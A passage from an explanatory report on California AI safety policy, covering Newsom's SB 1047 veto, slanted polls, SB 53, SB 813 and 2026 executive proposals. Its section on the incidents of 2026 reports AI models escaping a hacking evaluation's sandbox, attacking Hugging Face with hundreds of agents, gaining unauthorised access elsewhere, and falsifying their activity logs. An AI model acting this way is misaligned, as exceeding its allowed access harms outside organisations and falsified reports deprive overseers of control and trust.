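Newsom agreed with part of Lofgren and Eshoo's case. They had written that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis and put speculative misuse ahead of demonstrable misuse. Newsom drew the same contrast in September and called for "empirical evidence and science" in his veto message. He rejected their argument that California should defer to Congress. The overlap does not prove that he took the idea from them, but it is closer than any overlap between his message and Li's article.

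In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, attributed some of the controversy over SB 1047 to its first version (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). That version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that they thought could have reached far into open-source development. They still favoured a mandatory baseline of transparency and care. Wiener had fixed much of what they criticised before Newsom received the bill, but by then opponents had spent months organising against the earlier drafts.

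### What the polls measured

Both sides cited polls to claim public support. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, reported 80 percent support nationally and 77 percent among California voters in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Opponents cited a poll by the firm Bold Decision, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), which found more voters against the bill than for it.

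The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, wrote the questions for the best of the polls with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the answers of 1,018 likely California voters in mid-September. AIPI had used its own wording in an earlier poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024).

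| Poll | What respondents read first | For the bill | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI alone | Safety tests, liability for catastrophes, and worries about small developers | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI with Ball | The bill's main duties and both sides' arguments | 62% | 25% |
| AIPI with Ball, later question | Names and arguments of prominent supporters and critics | 48% | 33% |
| Rosenblatt | Fines on small start-ups, "state bureaucrats" and companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |

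Bold Decision's poll question was badly slanted. The firm told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed officials, although the bill's thresholds excluded such companies. The California Chamber of Commerce told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. The mention of a new state regulator was roughly accurate, since the bill still included one when the poll ran from 9 to 12 August.

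If wording can move support between 28 and 62 percent, many voters probably had no firm opinion of their own. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to people politically than other issues. None of these questions covered whether anyone would vote differently because of SB 1047, which is what a governor considering a veto would most want to know.

The third row shows responses to a question that named Hinton and Bengio among the bill's supporters, alongside Musk, a large trade union and the Los Angeles Times. The critics named included Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco. The bill led by 15 points, compared with 37 when voters read only a description and the arguments. This is not a clean test of the scientists' influence, because respondents saw many names at once and were asked which side they agreed with. But there is no sign that naming famous people on both sides helped the bill.

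### Telling the explanations apart

The same weekend he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed limits on self-driving trucks, saying he had offered amendments that the other side did not accept. Wiener said the governor's office gave him no such input on SB 1047 while he could still change it. If that is right, Newsom was probably not looking for a version he could sign, and defects in particular clauses are unlikely to have been decisive. He may have objected to the whole approach, wanted to avoid a fight with the industry, or both.

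Newsom's convictions and his donors' interests are hard to separate as motives because they pointed the same way. Records of his calls, his staff's analysis of the bill, early drafts of the veto message and evidence of when he made up his mind could help. Politico called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year, and reported that critics had hoped he would stop the bill as it advanced. If he was already leaning against it in August, the professors had to change his mind, which is harder than persuading someone undecided.

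The letter may not have swayed the legislature either, even though the legislature approved the bill. The Senate had backed it almost unanimously before Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig wrote their letter, and opposition grew afterwards.

The most plausible explanation is that Newsom was wary of the bill from the start, that the split among experts let him veto it without appearing to reject science, and that few voters cared enough to punish him. The letter could affect only the split among experts, and Li had already published her article against the bill a day earlier.

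## What have later laws and events shown about the letter's warnings?

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig predicted that by August 2025 it would be more evident that stripping down SB 1047 was a mistake. Seven weeks before that deadline, a group that Newsom had set up published its findings on AI policy.

### The report Newsom commissioned

Newsom had asked three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic critic; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but one section covered what had changed since the veto.

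Since the letter, evidence has grown that AI models could help novices with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models. Much of it came from AI companies' own tests. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

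On a generous reading, the forecast came true, because the next generation of models was more capable and its makers were more worried about it. But no catastrophe had occurred, and the report noted that some experts still thought such harms were decades away while others expected them within months. Whether the veto now looked like a mistake depended on how good a remedy one thought SB 1047 was, a question Bommasani and colleagues declined to discuss.

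The California Report on Frontier AI Policy weakened two of Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, but the report counted simulations, historical comparison and scientific prediction as evidence, and noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. He had also objected to singling out models by size and cost. The report called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

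Bengio and Lessig reviewed a draft of the report in March 2025, and the report took much of its account of AI's risks from an international scientific assessment that Bengio had led. No one has shown that the letter had as clear an influence.

### How much of the "bare minimum" became law?

On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

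SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess each covered model before release; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the assessments of each new model |
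| Liability | Reasonable care, with damages and penalties tied to the cost of training | No new liability for harm; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Shutdown | Ability to halt every model under the developer's control | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, though developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
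| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's transparency requirements but dropped most of its other provisions. The largest loss is the outside standard, which would have let a court find a company's precautions inadequate. Under SB 53, a company can comply by writing a lenient framework and following it, as long as the framework addresses the topics the law lists.

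SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the attorney general fine a large developer simply for breaking its own framework. This addresses the professors' complaint that nobody could hold companies to their promises. But the maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

The legislature weakened the bill shortly before passing it. The changes, which the California Assembly's privacy committee listed in September 2025, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A July version would also have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model, according to an earlier Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*,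 attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

The whistleblower protections, which the professors had singled out for praise, shrank too. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised SB 53's protections as too narrow. "Illusion" is a little strong, because the law does help safety staff who suffer retaliation. Once they show that their disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53.

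SB 1047 would have protected any employee who reported a danger that broke no law. SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who does the same. SB 53 prohibits so little that many of the dangers such an engineer might notice would not be violations.

### SB 813 and the professors' second letter

On 17 April 2025, while Li's group was still at work, all four professors and 17 other people signed another letter to California's lawmakers. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, published it. The letter supported SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would have had the attorney general accredit private bodies to write AI safety standards and assess developers against them. The scheme was to be "entirely voluntary", and developers who joined would receive certain legal protections.

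When the four supported SB 1047 in 2024, they argued against relying on voluntary commitments, but in SB 813 they endorsed a voluntary scheme that offered legal protection as a reward for joining. The two positions are compatible if SB 813 was meant to supplement stronger laws, and the letter supporting it did say that many of its signatories thought more had to be done. But that letter also called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet".

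Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the enacted version. The Government Operations Agency, instead of the attorney general, designates independent verification organizations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verifiers must obtain the designation by 2028, but developers do not have to use a verifier.

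The law keeps the professors' central idea of expert bodies recognised by the state, and developers can still choose whether to use them. Kalkar and colleagues' summary mentions no legal protection for companies that submit to an assessment, which was the main incentive in the version the professors endorsed. Without such protection, a developer's reasons to take part would have to come from its customers, its insurers or concern for its reputation.

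SB 813 does not prove that expert letters work. Seventeen months passed between the letter and Newsom's signature, during which the bill changed and AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Connecticut and Virginia also passed laws on verification bodies in 2026, so the idea had support well beyond the signatories. The scheme is voluntary, which gives companies less reason to oppose it. The same four people had supported SB 1047, which failed, so their support cannot explain why the two bills fared differently.

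### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off their usual safety filters. It had told them to hack, but not to leave the test. OpenAI said the models were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

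Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The research group METR found that agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs. Anthropic and Meta disclosed other cases in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May.

These events resemble what the professors feared from autonomous agents, though on a much smaller scale. None of the reported incidents came close to meeting SB 1047's definition of a critical harm, and they happened about a year after the forecast's deadline.

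Later events are better evidence for the professors' argument that the public could not rely on companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack but restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

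At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, and no such harm had occurred. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage.

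It is less clear whether the incident fits the fourth kind, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and falsifying logs is a different behaviour. METR's report came out after Snow testified. His office nevertheless told Mission Local in September that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. That is true, but this incident may still have been reportable.

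OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Would SB 1047 have required a report?

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, so his claim is worth checking against the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

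The models were probably large and expensive enough to be covered. SB 1047 had no exception for incidents during tests, and it would have required a report even if no one was hurt. Two of its listed triggers for a report fit well: a model acting on its own in ways a user did not request, and a critical failure of technical controls.

The incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The better argument is that it did, because capable hacking agents with their safety filters off were more dangerous on the open internet than inside a test. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a danger without adding to it, but a company facing a 72-hour deadline would have been unwise to rely on that. Wiener is probably right, although the bill's text does not make it certain.

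It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was running an evaluation, though a court might have asked whether it was reasonable. The bill's duties to write a safety protocol and maintain a shutdown capability would have applied, since they began before training. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that had sponsored SB 1047, told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have helped. But the first audits were not due until 2026, and OpenAI's auditor might not have finished by the summer.

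Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought the federal government was the right regulator.

### Newsom revives the kill switch

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. Five days later he named four advisers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026): Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig were not on the list, although Hadfield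 had signed the SB 813 letter with them.

The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Some would restore what Newsom had vetoed. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models and would have to report more incidents. Others go well beyond SB 1047:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. SB 1047 let each developer write its own protocol and covered only the most expensive models.
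- Independent experts would test models throughout training, development and deployment. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance once a year.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 only required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that a model could help create another dangerous one.

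The power to impose a cap would be held in reserve. *Newsom*, an AI Special Session campaign page calling for an immediate cap, quotes the state's report as saying "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." None of the main proposals in the governor's announcement would make developers liable for harm. Liability was one of the most contested parts of SB 1047.

Newsom was now proposing rules closer to those for aircraft and medicines, which the professors had used as a comparison, than to the self-assessment in SB 1047. His office said the matter was urgent because of dozens of recent incidents and companies' efforts to automate AI research.

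These were still only proposals at the start of December. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Newsom was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called lawmakers back. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) then reported that Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies implement new safety laws faster once they passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that in September Becerra had not committed to Newsom's ideas. After the November report, however, he promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

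### Did waiting produce better rules?

Newsom's defenders can argue that the delay was useful, since nobody drafting a bill in early 2024 could have learned from the Hugging Face attack. His spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". SB 53 also deals more directly than SB 1047 with the kind of problem that arose in 2026. It requires large developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks. SB 1047 had no equivalent rule for regular reports on internal use.

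This argument works best for the new proposals on containment and self-improvement. It works less well for shutdown and outside checks, which were already in the 2024 bill and which Newsom's advisers recommended again two years later. SB 53's narrow reporting rule did not result from new evidence either. Li's group had recommended both incident reporting and third-party evaluation, but the legislature narrowed the reporting and did not require the evaluation. SB 1047 could also have adapted to some extent, since the state would have revised its computing thresholds every year.

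Illinois has since adopted one of the missing provisions. Kalkar and colleagues report that a law it passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.
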